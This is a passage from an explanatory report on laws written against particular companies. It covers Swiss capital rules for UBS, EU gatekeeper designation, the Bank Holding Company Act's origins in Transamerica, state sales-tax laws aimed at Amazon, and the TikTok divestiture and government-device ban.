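UBS estimates that the 90% version would add about $16 billion to the CET1 requirement of its main operating bank, according to EconoTimes' *Swiss Lawmakers Advance 90% Capital Proposal for Foreign Subsidiaries* (2026). The bank argues that the rules are much stricter than those its foreign competitors face. In 2025 newspapers reported that its executives had considered moving the headquarters to the United States, though UBS said it wanted to stay in Switzerland. The threat is credible enough to affect the debate, because a global bank can move its legal home more easily than a taxi service can move its customers. But UBS would need a foreign regulator's approval, and any lighter rules it got might not last.

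On 24 November 2026 the economic committee of the larger chamber, the National Council, also backed 90%, by 13 votes to 12. The full National Council will vote on the bill next. The Swiss Bankers Association attacked the committee's decision within hours and warned of effects far beyond UBS, according to *Swiss Bankers Association makes urgent appeal to National Council* (2026). *Bakslag för UBS* (Colliander, 2026) reports that the Swedish investor Cevian has reduced its stake in the bank.

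UBS has strong reasons to fight stricter rules in parliament, because it would have little chance of overturning them once they passed. The Swiss constitution requires courts to apply federal statutes, so no judge can annul one as unconstitutional. Opponents could force a popular vote by collecting 50,000 signatures within 100 days, but a campaign against stricter rules for the bank that absorbed Credit Suisse would be hard to win.

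### Designation under the Digital Markets Act

The EU's Digital Markets Act of 2022 regulates the largest technology companies without naming any of them. The European Commission decides which companies are "gatekeepers", and for which of their services. Gatekeepers must follow rules such as letting users remove preinstalled apps and not favouring their own services in rankings, and they can be fined up to 10% of worldwide turnover.

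A company is presumed to be one if it meets three conditions:

- It has had EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three financial years, or an average market value of at least €75 billion in the last one, and offers the same service in at least three member states.
- The service has at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and 10,000 business users a year there.
- It has reached those user numbers in each of the last three years.

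Companies that meet the thresholds must report themselves, and can then try to show that they are not gatekeepers. The Commission can also designate a company below the thresholds after an investigation.

Critics thought the act's numerical thresholds were aimed at a list of American companies. Andreas Schwab, who led the European Parliament's work on the act, told the Financial Times in 2021 that it should concentrate on the largest few. But the criteria did not produce a fixed list. In September 2023 the Commission designated five American companies, Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft, along with ByteDance. In May 2024 it added Booking, which runs its travel site from Amsterdam. The Commission left out some services that met the thresholds, including Gmail and Apple's iMessage, because their owners persuaded it that the services were not important gateways between businesses and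 consumers.

ByteDance challenged its designation in November 2023. It argued that most of its market value came from China, that TikTok was a newcomer challenging Meta and Google, and that many of its users also used rival platforms. In July 2024 the EU's General Court rejected the challenge. It reasoned that a company's worldwide value shows its financial strength, wherever it earns the money. It also found that TikTok may have been a challenger in 2018 but had since grown to about half the size of Facebook or Instagram in the EU. The judges found some errors in the Commission's reasoning but concluded that they did not affect the result, and rejected ByteDance's claims of unequal treatment.

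In the United States that same summer, ByteDance was fighting a statute that applied to it by name. In the EU, it could respond before the Commission designated it, and judges then checked the Commission's reasons against criteria that also applied to Meta. The EU's method took longer to bring a company under the law, but it gave ByteDance much weaker grounds to complain of being singled out. ByteDance appealed to the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court.

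## Which laws written for one company became general rules?

The EU's Digital Markets Act was general from the start, even if its drafters had particular companies in mind. Several American laws became general only later, after companies they didn't cover had prospered. The most complete example is the Bank Holding Company Act of 1956. Congress aimed it largely at one Californian group, Transamerica, and it now covers the owners of nearly all US commercial banking.

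### The case against Transamerica

A. P. Giannini opened a bank in San Francisco in 1904 and built it into Bank of America, partly by absorbing more than 550 Californian banks and branches. Federal law kept a bank from opening branches in other states. A holding company, which owns other companies, could avoid this limit by owning a separate bank in each state. Giannini set up a holding company, Transamerica, in 1928, and by 1937 it owned banks in California, Oregon, Nevada, Washington and Arizona.

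Holding companies could also own businesses that banks could not. Transamerica owned a fish packer, a metal fabricator, an ocean shipping firm and taxis, according to *That Which We Call a Bank* (Omarova and Tahyar, 2012), a history of the act. Critics feared that such a group would lend depositors' money to its own companies or press borrowers to buy from them.

In April 1938 President Roosevelt asked Congress to separate banks from holding companies. ProMarket's *Antimonopoly Banking After the New Deal* (2025) identifies Transamerica as his administration's particular target. The bill failed, as did every similar bill over the next fifteen years.

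The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, then tried using existing antitrust law. The Clayton Act of 1914 barred a company from buying shares in others if this might substantially lessen competition between them or tend to create a monopoly. In 1948 the Fed's board charged Transamerica with breaking that rule. It calculated that the group, counting Bank of America, held 41% of the bank offices, 39% of the deposits and half the loans in its five states. In March 1952 the board ordered Transamerica to sell all its banks except Bank of America.

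The Third Circuit appeals court set aside the board's order in *Transamerica Corp v. Board of Governors of Federal Reserve System* (1953). Judge Maris thought the board had contradicted itself by finding that banks compete locally, because most customers need one they can visit, and then measuring Transamerica's share across five states. The board had also rejected the company's evidence about competition in individual communities. Of the 48 banks in the case, 38 had no sister bank in the same community. Transamerica also no longer owned any of Bank of America. It had been disposing of its shares since 1937 and gave up the last of them in October 1952.

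The Fed objected to the group's overall size, but the Clayton Act dealt with competition in particular markets. Maris accepted that it might be wise to limit "this banking colossus" by other means, including legislation. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case, and the Fed's defeat strengthened the argument for a new statute that would not require proof of harm to competition.

### What Transamerica had to give up

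Small-town bankers pressed hardest for the act, because they feared competition from large banks based in other states. President Eisenhower signed it on 9 May 1956. It defined a bank holding company as one that held at least 25% of the voting shares in each of two or more banks. Such a company had to:

- register with the Fed and accept its supervision;
- get the Fed's permission before buying another bank;
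- stay out of other states, unless a state's law expressly let outside companies buy its banks;
- dispose of most businesses unrelated to banking.

The act was never strictly a single-company law, since the Fed estimated that it would cover 46 companies, according to Falco (1973), *Section 7 of the Clayton Act and "Control" in Bank Holding*. But the Fed had sought it largely because of Transamerica, which Omarova and Tahyar describe as the act's one political target.

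Transamerica anticipated the act, which let companies keep the banks they already had. Its chairman, Frank Belgrano, raised $52 million by issuing shares and bought 18 banks in six more states in 1956. Many of the purchases closed shortly before midnight on 8 May, the night before Eisenhower signed the act, according to American Banker's *Interstate Was the Guiding Idea from the Start*.

Transamerica still had to choose between banks and its other businesses, and it chose insurance. The Federal Reserve Board's *Minutes for December 11, 1957* (1957) describe Transamerica's plan to leave banking. The company would transfer its shares in 23 banks to a new company, Firstamerica, and then distribute all of Firstamerica's shares to its own shareholders. The board certified that the plan served the purposes of the act. Transamerica needed that certification to seek a ruling that its shareholders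 would owe no extra income tax.

The act split the group but kept its banks together. Firstamerica, later renamed First Interstate, began with banks in eleven western states and remained profitable across state lines for decades. The ban on interstate purchases kept it from expanding into new states, but also kept most competitors from building a similar group.

### The exemption for owners of one bank

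The Bank Holding Company Act of 1956 did not cover a company that owned only one bank. The Fed's chairman, William Martin, had asked Congress in 1955 to include such companies, because an owner could abuse one bank as easily as several. Senator Robertson opposed this, saying that these owners were investors who "do not want more banks". Many were local business families who owned the town bank along with another firm. Mahon's *Bank Holding Company Act of 1956* explains that including them would also have lost votes the bill needed to pass.

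The exemption caused little trouble for ten years. About 117 companies used it in 1956. By 1965 there were 550, but their banks held only $15.1 billion in deposits, an average of about $27 million per company. By the end of 1969 more than 890 companies held about $181 billion, or 43% of all deposits in insured commercial banks. Congress had written the exemption for small banks, but large ones had begun to use it, which raised the average to about $200 million.

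A large bank could do this by setting up a parent company that owned no other bank. The parent could then go into insurance, real estate or computer services, businesses that the act closed to most regulated holding companies. It could also help the bank raise money. Federal rules capped the interest that banks paid on deposits, but Mengle, in *Banking Under Changing Rules*, describes how the parent could sell short-term debt and pass the proceeds to its bank. Thirty-four large banks, including the six largest in the country, had set up such a parent or announced plans for one by the end of 1968.

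*Historical Review of "Umbrella Supervision" by the Board of Governors* (Greenlee, 2008) quotes a congressional staff report that compared the two groups that year. The Fed supervised 106 holding companies with $48.9 billion in deposits, while another 783 existing or proposed companies, with $108.2 billion, were exempt. Fed chairman Arthur Burns told senators in 1970 that it was "discriminatory" to keep applying the rules only to the smaller group.

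The small bankers who had won the exemption in 1956 now wanted to end it. Many of them used it themselves, but they feared the large banks more than losing it. In December 1970 Congress changed the definition to cover control of "any bank". Existing companies could continue for ten years any activities they were already carrying on by 30 June 1968. Mengle found that the number of one-bank companies more than doubled between May 1968 and December 1970, probably because banks hoped to qualify for such a concession before Congress acted.

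The 1970 law also let the Fed decide case by case which other activities were related closely enough to banking for a holding company to take up. This made regulation much less burdensome. In 1970, 28 of the 100 largest US banking organisations were not part of a holding company, and by the end of 1981 all of the 100 largest were. At the end of 2023 there were 3,407 top-level holding companies, whose banks held 95% of the country's commercial banking assets, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Bank Holding Companies* (2024).

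The act became the basis for the Fed's supervision of whole banking groups, including its capital requirements for parent companies. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress extended similar supervision to other financial companies that officials judge important enough to threaten the whole system. A main reason for the act had been to stop Transamerica from expanding across state lines, but Congress repealed the limits on interstate banking in 1994.

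### Amendments with one company in mind

Congress also wrote two of the later amendments with a single company in mind. The 1956 act had deliberately left out the estate of Alfred I. duPont, a trust that controlled numerous banks and the Florida East Coast Railway. In 1963 the railway's workers went on strike. Their unions believed the estate's wealth was helping the railway hold out, though the railway's executives denied receiving any money. The unions lobbied to bring the estate under the act.

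Congress made the Bank Holding Company Act more general in 1966 by ending its exemption for long-term trusts. The Alfred I. duPont estate sold its banks and kept the Florida East Coast Railway, where the strike lasted until 1976, so the change did little for the unions that had asked for it.

In 1970 Congress redefined a bank as an institution that both accepted deposits payable on demand and made commercial loans. The change favoured the Boston Safe Deposit and Trust Company, which managed money for wealthy clients and made no ordinary business loans. The Fed did not object, and told senators that it would probably affect only one institution.

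Other companies used the new definition in the 1980s. A retailer or stockbroker could buy an insured bank, stop it from making commercial loans, and own it without becoming a bank holding company. Sears, J.C. Penney and Merrill Lynch all owned one of these "nonbank banks". Deposits at Sears's grew from $27 million to $1.05 billion in one year. By 1987 there were more than 200 nonbank banks, and regulators had over 200 more applications.

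In 1984 the Fed tried to close the gap by redefining "demand deposit" and "commercial loan" in its own rules. The Supreme Court ruled against it in 1986. The Fed had wide discretion over what holding companies could do, but it could not change which companies counted as holding companies by rewriting a definition that Congress had settled on as a compromise. Congress changed the definition in 1987.

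### New York's "Amazon law"

State sales taxes followed a similar course, although the rule that became general was not the one New York wrote for Amazon. In 1992 the US Supreme Court confirmed that a state could make a retailer collect sales tax only if the retailer had a physical presence there, such as a shop or a warehouse. Customers of retailers without one owed the tax themselves, but few paid it. In most states, Amazon could therefore offer lower prices than local shops.

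Amazon had no shops in New York, but it did have affiliates, people who linked to its products on their own websites and earned a commission when a visitor bought something. In 2008 the state legislature passed a law that treats such referrals as evidence of a seller's presence in the state. If a seller pays New York residents to refer customers, and those referrals bring in more than $10,000 a year, the law presumes that it is soliciting business in the state and must collect sales tax. The seller can try to prove otherwise, according to the law firm Day Pitney, which calls the statute the first of its kind.

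The law did not name Amazon, and it also applied to Overstock, another online retailer. Both companies sued. While the case went on, other states copied the law, and Amazon responded by dropping its affiliates in those states. It did so in North Carolina and Rhode Island within days of each other, as Tartakoff reported at the time. Without affiliates in a state, Amazon had no presence there and so no duty to collect sales tax.

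Rhode Island later acknowledged that its law had raised no revenue. The state's treasurer called for repeal because the law was hurting small businesses that had relied partly on Amazon's commissions, according to the Pew Charitable Trusts' *The Amazon Tax War Escalates* (2010). By mid-2011 Amazon had also cut off affiliates in Connecticut, Illinois and Arkansas, and then in California. In a letter quoted in HotHardware's *Amazon Terminates Affiliates In Battle Over State Taxes*, Amazon told its Connecticut affiliates that "big-box retailers" had backed the law there to harm a competitor.

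In 2010, Colorado instead required online retailers that did not collect the tax to tell customers that they owed it. Amazon dropped its Colorado affiliates too, although the requirement applied to retailers with or without affiliates. Mazerov argued in *Michael Mazerov, Senior Fellow, on Amazon's Cancellation of Its Colorado Affiliate Program* that the company simply wanted to protect its price advantage over local merchants.

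In New York, Amazon kept its affiliates and challenged the law in court. It lost in March 2013, when the state's highest court ruled that the law did not violate the Commerce Clause or due process (Justia, *Overstock.com, Inc. v State Dep't of Taxation & Fin*, 2013). The majority reasoned that an outside company had enough of a presence in the state if residents actively sought customers for it. One judge dissented because he saw the affiliates' links as ordinary advertising. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case that December (SCOTUSblog, *Overstock.com, Inc. v. New York State Department of Taxation and Finance*, 2013).

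By then Amazon was building warehouses closer to its customers, which gave it a physical presence in more and more states. Once it was collecting sales tax and many of its smaller competitors were not, it had more to gain from a general rule. It supported a federal bill that would have let states require all but the smallest remote sellers to collect the tax. The Senate passed the bill in 2013, but the House never voted on it. From April 2017 Amazon collected tax on its own sales in every state that had a general sales tax.

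The general rule came from South Dakota. In 2015 Justice Kennedy, writing separately in a case about Colorado's notice law, had suggested that the Court reconsider the physical presence requirement. The next year South Dakota passed a statute that would test it, covering any seller with more than $100,000 in annual sales into the state or at least 200 separate transactions there. In June 2018 the Supreme Court ruled five to four for the state and against the retailers Wayfair, Newegg and Overstock in *South Dakota v. Wayfair*. Kennedy wrote the opinion.

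Other states quickly adopted their own thresholds, and by 2023 every state with a general sales tax had one. Most of the items sold on Amazon come from independent sellers, so the states also passed marketplace rules, which make the platform collect the tax on those sales. The rules also apply to eBay, Etsy and Walmart's website. New York's link-based law matters little now, because a seller with substantial sales in the state will usually meet the threshold whether or not it pays anyone for links.

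### From five names to a list

Recent laws about Chinese suppliers have become more general by another route, in which Congress replaces or supplements names with a list that officials maintain. The BIOSECURE Act is the clearest example. It restricts what federal agencies, and companies working on federal contracts and grants, may buy from certain biotechnology firms. The version that the House passed in September 2024, by 306 votes to 81, named five companies:

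- BGI, a gene-sequencing group, and MGI, a maker of sequencing machines that grew out of it;
- Complete Genomics, MGI's American subsidiary;
- WuXi AppTec and WuXi Biologics, which develop and manufacture drugs for other companies.

The bill's supporters said that these companies had ties to the Chinese state or military and could expose Americans' genetic data. Because the bill named them, drug makers would also have known immediately which suppliers to leave. The 2024 bill already let officials designate other companies in addition to those it named, much as the TikTok law does.

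Opponents objected mainly to the list of companies named in the bill. Representative Jim McGovern, whose Massachusetts district includes a city where WuXi Biologics had planned a factory, complained that Congress had no fair process for deciding which companies belonged on it. Senator Rand Paul also opposed the bill. Drug companies worried about the cost of switching suppliers. In a 2024 survey by the industry group BIO, 79% of the 124 companies that answered had at least one contract with a Chinese-owned or China-based manufacturer. Congress left the bill out of that year's defence act.

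A revised version, which names no company, became law on 18 December 2025 as part of the next defence act. The White House budget office must publish a list of "biotechnology companies of concern" within a year, and the list must include biotechnology companies that the Pentagon has already identified as Chinese military companies. The office can add others that are under a foreign adversary's control and pose a security risk. It must tell those companies which criteria it relied on, and they can respond.

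The two WuXi companies gained most from the change. Removing BGI and MGI from the bill did not help them much, because they were already on the Pentagon's January 2025 list. Neither WuXi company was on that list, so officials would have to make a case against each. WuXi's customers also gained time, because the purchasing ban starts only after officials publish the list of designated companies and revise the procurement rules. Competitors such as Samsung Biologics in South Korea and Lonza in Switzerland stand to gain if drug makers leave WuXi as a precaution, which some may do before any designation.

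### After Kaspersky and Huawei

Congress kept its bans on Kaspersky and Huawei after courts upheld them, but it also gave officials general powers over other suppliers. The 2018 ban named Huawei and four other Chinese companies, and it let the Defense Department add others connected to the Chinese government. In December 2018 Congress created a council of officials who can recommend removing any supplier's products from federal systems. The supplier gets notice and a chance to respond, and it can challenge an order in court.

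The council's process went almost unused for years. The first public order came in September 2025, nearly seven years after the law, and concerned Acronis, a Swiss maker of backup and security software. Meanwhile, Congress kept passing laws that named companies, probably because that was faster.

Another general power, which President Trump created by executive order in 2019, lets the Commerce Department block foreign technology from the whole US market, not only from government systems. The department issued its first outright ban under the order in June 2024, barring Kaspersky from selling antivirus software to anyone in the United States. In January 2025 it used the power against a class of products, restricting cars with connected hardware or software from companies tied to China or Russia.

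The telecom regulator, the FCC, has extended its own rules furthest. A law that took effect in 2020 told it to keep a list of equipment that threatens national security. The list began in 2021 with the five Chinese companies from the 2018 ban, and the FCC added Kaspersky and several Chinese telephone companies the next year. In late 2024 Congress passed a provision requiring the FCC to add two Chinese drone makers, DJI and Autel, if no security agency reviewed their products within a year. That provision led to a broader rule in December 2025, when the FCC listed new foreign-made drones from any company or country. It later exempted some of them.

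### The unused half of the TikTok law

No president appears to have used the general part of the TikTok law to designate another app. A designation would be hard to miss, because the act requires a public notice and a public report to Congress. Apple and Google removed the video editor CapCut and the social network Lemon8 from their US app stores in January 2025 because ByteDance owned both, which meant the part of the act that names ByteDance already covered them.

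One reason may be that the general part covers only services with shared content, which includes social networks but may not include shopping apps or chatbots. After the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek became popular in early 2025, members of Congress introduced new bills that named it. Trump's attitude probably matters more. He spent most of 2025 postponing enforcement against TikTok, so he had little reason to add more companies.

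### Why some rules spread and others did not

In banking and sales tax, some of the pressure to widen the laws came from competitors of the companies they didn't cover. Small bankers and insurance agents lobbied to end the one-bank exemption, and Amazon supported a national tax rule when it was already collecting sales tax in a growing number of states. A targeted company has little reason to defend gaps in a law that it can no longer use.

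Rules became general only when the officials who had the power to extend them also wanted to do so. The Fed asked for authority over one-bank companies fifteen years before receiving it, and collected figures showing how much the exemption had grown. The FCC has been eager to add to its list. Applying the general part of the TikTok law depends on the president, who has to weigh security against trade negotiations and the app's popularity with voters.

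It is hard to tell how much the original laws contributed, because the general rules might have come anyway. Congress had been considering bills on all large bank holding companies since 1938, and states had been trying to tax remote sellers since long before Amazon existed. The targeted laws probably affected the timing and details more than the outcome. The 1956 act set up a system of supervision that the Fed could later extend, and states learned from the failures of the Amazon laws that companies could too easily escape a rule based on affiliates.

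The details of a law written for one company can matter for a long time. The drafters of the 1956 act were focused on a company that owned many banks, so they exempted any company that owned only one, however large that bank was. A size limit on the exempt bank would have protected the small-town owners and still stopped the country's six largest banks from using the exemption.

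## How do companies avoid a law written for them?

Large banks escaped the 1956 limits on bank holding companies by setting up parent companies that owned only one bank. A law that names its target is harder to avoid this way. Yet TikTok is still available in the United States almost two years after a ban on it took effect, and federal agencies may now allow it on work phones.

Compliance, avoidance and non-enforcement are easy to confuse, since in each case the company stays in business and pays no fine. A company that complies gives up what the legislature wanted it to give up, as Transamerica did when it separated its banks from its insurance business. A company that avoids the law continues the activity that worried legislators, but in a form the law's wording doesn't cover. Under non-enforcement, the law still covers the company, but officials choose not to apply it.

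### A year without enforcement

TikTok shut down its American service on 18 January 2025, the day after the Supreme Court upheld the 2024 act, and Apple and Google removed the app from their stores. The service returned within a day, after President-elect Donald Trump promised a delay. On 20 January he ordered the Attorney General not to enforce the act for 75 days.

The act lets the president extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, after certifying to Congress that ByteDance has found a way to divest, has made significant progress and has binding agreements in place. Trump certified none of this, but paused enforcement and then renewed the pause. The White House's *Executive Order 14352* (2025) gives the expiry dates of the first four orders as 5 April, 19 June, 17 September and 16 December 2025. That order, the fifth, was signed on 25 September and paused enforcement for another 120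 days, until late January 2026.

App stores and hosting companies took most of the risk, because the act fines them and not TikTok. The fine can reach $5,000 per user, or $850 billion for TikTok's 170 million American users. Apple and Google waited until mid-February 2025 to restore the app, after Attorney General Pam Bondi wrote to reassure them.

Bondi's letters to technology companies became public that July. In *The Government's Astonishing Constitutional Claims on TikTok*, Rozenshtein (2025) found two main claims in them. In some letters, the Justice Department gave up its right to sue the companies over the periods covered by Trump's orders. Bondi also argued that an abrupt shutdown would interfere with the president's constitutional duties in national security and foreign affairs, so the act should be read as leaving his powers in those areas alone.

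Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota who had defended the act, rejects both claims. The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate trade with foreign countries, so a president has no general right to set aside a trade law that complicates his diplomacy. In 2015 the Supreme Court let a president disregard a statute about passports, but it limited that ruling to the power to recognise foreign states and their borders. And courts read a statute narrowly to avoid a constitutional problem only if its wording is unclear.

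His last point is the strongest. Congress set a time limit and conditions for delays, which would mean nothing if the president could suspend the act whenever he thought it inconvenient. Prosecutors do choose which cases to bring, but Trump's orders went further by promising in advance that a whole group of companies could break the law. The September order also seems inconsistent. In it, Trump accepts that the ban took effect on 19 January 2025, then tells the Attorney General to assure providers that "there has been no violation of the Act".

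The pause worked because only the Attorney General can enforce the act. Trump's order called any attempt by states or private parties to enforce it an encroachment on his powers. But the protection may not last. Rozenshtein doubts that the letters would bind a later administration, and the usual time limit for federal civil penalties is five years. A president who takes office in January 2029 would therefore have about a year to sue over the earliest conduct.

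### What ByteDance sold and what it kept

The September order also approved a plan to end the ban by moving TikTok's US app to a joint venture owned by several investors. Trump determined in advance that this would count as a "qualified divestiture", the kind of sale that lifts the ban, as soon as the parties signed the agreements.

The deal closed on 22 January 2026. Silver Lake's *TikTok USDS Joint Venture LLC Established in Compliance with U.S. Regulatory Requirements* describes the ownership:

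- Silver Lake, an American private equity firm, holds 15%.
- Oracle, the American cloud computing company, holds 15%.
- MGX, an investment firm from Abu Dhabi, holds 15%.
- ByteDance holds 19.9%.
- Eight smaller investors share the remaining 35.1%. They include the family office of the computer maker Michael Dell and affiliates of two American investment firms, Susquehanna and General Atlantic.

ByteDance kept 19.9% of TikTok's US venture, just under the 20% that would count as foreign control under the act. It is still the largest single shareholder, according to Trivium China's *TikTok announces deal to keep its US operation* (2026). Axios' *TikTok divestiture deal closes* reports that affiliates of firms that already owned part of ByteDance hold nearly a third. Together, ByteDance and its existing backers own about half of the venture. Most of those backers aren't Chinese, so their shares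 don't count towards the 20%.

The venture controls American users' data, which Oracle stores, and decides how to moderate content. It also reviews the app's code and retrains the recommendation algorithm on American data. ByteDance still owns the algorithm and licenses it to the venture.

Most of TikTok's US commercial business remains outside the joint venture. TikTok's existing US companies, which MLex's *TikTok sets up USDS joint venture under Trump executive order* (2026) identifies as ByteDance's, still run online shopping, advertising and marketing. They also manage "interoperability", which lets Americans see videos from abroad and American creators reach foreign viewers. Shou Chew, who runs TikTok worldwide, sits on the venture's seven-member, majority-American board. The venture's chief executive and head of security both previously worked for TikTok.

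The deal valued the American business at about $14 billion. Analysts put its yearly advertising revenue at roughly the same amount, so the price was very low.

### Is there still an "operational relationship"?

The 19.9% stake was evidently designed to meet the act's ownership test. The act also requires the deal to rule out "any operational relationship" between the American app and its former affiliates under foreign control, including "any cooperation with respect to the operation of a content recommendation algorithm" and any data-sharing agreement.

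Trump found that the deal met the law's requirements because the venture would operate the algorithm and the code, an American company would store sensitive data, and trusted security partners would monitor software updates and oversee the algorithm's retraining. In a Lawfare essay, Rozenshtein set out the most favourable reading, that Congress never wanted to ban TikTok and that this deal keeps the app while removing Chinese control. He doubts that it removes that control, because outsiders cannot check how the licence works.

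Whether the deal complies with the act could depend on the licence. Klonick and Rozenshtein (2025) argued in *A TikTok 'Deal'?* that a single, complete transfer of the source code would probably satisfy the act, because the new company could then run and change the algorithm alone. If ByteDance kept supplying updates, bug fixes or technical support, the licence would almost certainly break the act. Even a licence that needed renewing would give ByteDance leverage. They also asked why the order required updates to be monitored intensely if the two companies had really separated.

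Neither company has published the licence. Senator Edward Markey, a Democrat who opposed the 2024 act, asked the venture for a copy in May 2026. In his letter, Markey (2026) argued that the licence is the kind of continuing relationship that Congress meant to end, and doubted that reviewing the code would reveal manipulation. A Justice Department official had told the courts in 2024 that TikTok's source code had about two billion lines and would take three years to review. According to PBS, John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, stressed before the deal closed that the law bars cooperation on the algorithm. The retraining is also not entirely new, since TikTok had adopted the practice earlier, according to FDD (2026), a Washington think tank that favours a hard line on China.

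The fullest case against the deal comes from *Tan v. Trump*, a lawsuit filed in March 2026 by two software engineers who own shares in TikTok's competitors. A former TikTok employee joined them under a pseudonym. In *Tan v. Trump Motion to Amend* (2026), their lawyer, Brendan Ballou, relays the employee's allegations that the venture has too few engineers to maintain the app and depends on ByteDance's lawyers, personnel staff and internal software. The employee also alleges that the venture's data scientists work with ByteDance employees, including some in China, and often send them aggregated results about American users.

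No court has tested these allegations. The venture's general counsel told the White House in March that ByteDance staff cannot directly access or retrieve data from the secured American system. Both accounts could be true, because aggregated results can leave the system without anyone in China accessing it.

Some of the evidence doesn't depend on the employee. Ballou found that Apple and Google still listed a ByteDance subsidiary as the publisher of the American app. He also quotes a 2024 court filing in which TikTok argued that it could not obey the act. TikTok wrote that a new owner's engineers would need years to learn the code and would need ByteDance's software tools, "which the Act prohibits". TikTok had a motive to make the act sound impossible to follow, but it read the ban on operational relationships as broadly then as the deal's critics do now.

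The critics have the better reading of the text. "Any operational relationship" is a broad phrase, and the venture announced on its first day that other TikTok companies would handle its advertising and shopping. Retraining a licensed algorithm may reduce the risk of manipulation, but the two companies still have to cooperate. The deal's main legal support is that Congress left the finding to the president. Klonick and Rozenshtein expect his finding to protect Apple and Google even if it was wrong, because the companies can say they relied on it.

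A court may never reach the question. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Zhaocheng Tan v. Donald Trump* summarises the government's defence, which is that the shareholders have no injury they can sue over and that they sued too late. The act allows 90 days, and the government counts them from the order of 25 September 2025, which it says was the last decision a court could review. The time limit would then have run out on 24 December, a month before the deal closed and before anyone outside could see its final terms. The petitioners count from 22 January 2026, when Trump announced that the deal was complete. In July the D.C. Circuit left the dispute to the judges who will hear the whole case, which was still pending in November.

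Congress has learned little more. TikTok agreed to send its security chief to a public session with Moolenaar's House Select Committee on China in September 2026 and then withdrew, according to the committee's *TikTok Breaks Commitment to Publicly Answer Questions* (2026). The Russian newspaper Kommersant (2026), citing the technology news site The Information, reported a new date of 15 December.

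TikTok survived until January 2026 because the government didn't enforce the law. Whether it has since complied with the law or avoided it depends on a licence that the public hasn't seen.

### The device ban and the word "owned"

The 2022 ban on government devices has no exception for a qualified divestiture, so the president's finding did not lift it. The ban covers "the social networking service TikTok" and "any successor application or service developed or provided by ByteDance Limited" or by "an entity owned by ByteDance Limited".

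The White House asked the Office of Legal Counsel whether its staff could use the new TikTok. In February 2026 the office advised that they could if the facts showed that the old risks were gone, and in March it accepted a letter from the venture's general counsel as sufficient evidence. The White House then told agencies that employees could download the app. The office gave its full reasoning in an opinion dated 16 July, signed by Assistant Attorney General T. Elliot Gaiser.

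Gaiser first had to explain why the ban on TikTok did not cover an app called TikTok. He reasoned that Congress had meant a particular service, not a name, so the ban would not apply if a stranger copied the app, or if TikTok went bankrupt and someone else started a new network under the same name. To identify the service, he looked to the rest of the sentence, where the successor clause covers only apps that ByteDance or its companies develop or provide. He concluded that the word "TikTok" had the same limit.

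He then asked whether ByteDance still developed or provided the app. He found that ByteDance did not provide it, because the venture now supplies it to Americans. He also found that ByteDance had not developed it, because the venture was retraining the algorithm, the app's most important component.

That left the 19.9% stake. If "owned" meant owning any part, the ban would still apply. Gaiser decided that it meant a controlling stake, for three reasons:

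- People who know how companies work don't describe a minor shareholder as the owner. Hardly anyone would say that an investor with some Meta shares owns Meta, but many would say it of Mark Zuckerberg, who controls the votes.
- The 2024 act tolerates a foreign stake below 20%. Since both laws deal with the same company and the same danger, a court would probably read them together.
- Congress wanted to keep federal data from the Chinese government. A controlling shareholder could order a company to hand data over, but a minority shareholder could not undo protections that the board had adopted.

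Gaiser conceded in the opinion that comparing the two laws could support the opposite conclusion. Congress put an exception for divestiture in the 2024 act but not in the device ban, perhaps because it wanted a stricter rule for government phones. Gaiser thought the ordinary meaning of ownership and the laws' shared purpose outweighed this difference. He also acknowledged that his conclusion depended on the facts, and that his reading of "owned" might be wrong if ByteDance turned out to have more influence than the venture had described. Most of his facts about the venture's safeguards came from the venture's own letter.

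Mike Masnick reads the law more simply in Techdirt's *Government Lawyers Say Trump Admin Can Use TikTok Again* (2026). He points out that Congress banned TikTok by name, ByteDance still owns a significant part of the business, and users never had to download a different app. He argues that Congress should repeal the ban if it thinks the new TikTok is safe.

Gaiser's reading of "owned" is reasonable taken alone, but his treatment of "developed" is much weaker. ByteDance's engineers wrote the app, and retraining a recommendation model changes what it recommends, not who built the software around it. The opinion addresses this in two sentences. Congress's 2017 ban on Kaspersky's products also counts against him. It covered any company in which Kaspersky had "majority ownership", which shows that Congress knew how to require a majority when it wanted to.

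On 10 August the White House budget office withdrew the instructions that had put the ban into effect. The three-sentence memo, *Rescission of M-23-13* (Vought, 2026), ends by stating that employees may use TikTok on government devices. It does not mention the separate rule for federal contractors, which defines TikTok the same way. The law has not changed, so a later administration could adopt Masnick's reading without asking Congress. The many states with their own device bans are free to disagree with the opinion now.

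### How other wordings would have turned out

ByteDance arranged its stake to satisfy the 2024 act, which also freed TikTok from a 2022 law that Congress had worded differently. Small changes to the successor clause would have prevented this.

| Wording | Would it cover the joint venture's TikTok? | What would end the ban? |
|---|---|---|
| An app from "an entity owned by ByteDance", as in the 2022 law | No, if "owned" means controlled. Yes, if any share is enough. | ByteDance giving up control, on the government's reading |
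| An app from any company in which ByteDance has "any ownership interest" | Yes, because of the 19.9% | ByteDance selling its last share |
| An app that ByteDance developed "in whole or in part" | Yes, because ByteDance wrote the original code | Someone rewriting the app |
| "TikTok, whoever owns it" | Yes | Congress repealing the ban |

The Kaspersky ban covers products that the company "developed or provided", "in whole or in part". The TikTok ban uses the first phrase but omits the second. If it had included "in whole or in part", the 2026 opinion would have needed a different argument, since retraining one component could not make the whole app the venture's work.

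The wording "any ownership interest" would have been the simplest way to keep the ban in force for as long as ByteDance had something to gain from the app, and it would have given ByteDance a clear way to escape the ban. But it would have treated a 0.1% stake like a 19.9% one, even though the smaller stake creates hardly any risk.

A rule against "TikTok, whoever owns it" would be a poor one, though it looks the toughest. It would still apply if an American company bought the whole business and replaced every line of code, and it might fail if the new owner changed the name. If it applied to the whole market, it would also be easier to attack in court, because a ban that no sale could lift would look more like a punishment. That risk is smaller for a ban on government phones, as Kaspersky's defeat in court showed.

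Drafters can also specify in the law how a company can escape it. In 2023, Montana passed a statewide TikTok ban that would become void if a company from outside the foreign adversary countries bought the app. A federal judge blocked the law before it took effect, so the clause was never tested. It would at least have raised the question of whether a sale had happened, which is narrower than the one Gaiser had to answer.

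### A subsidiary that did not work

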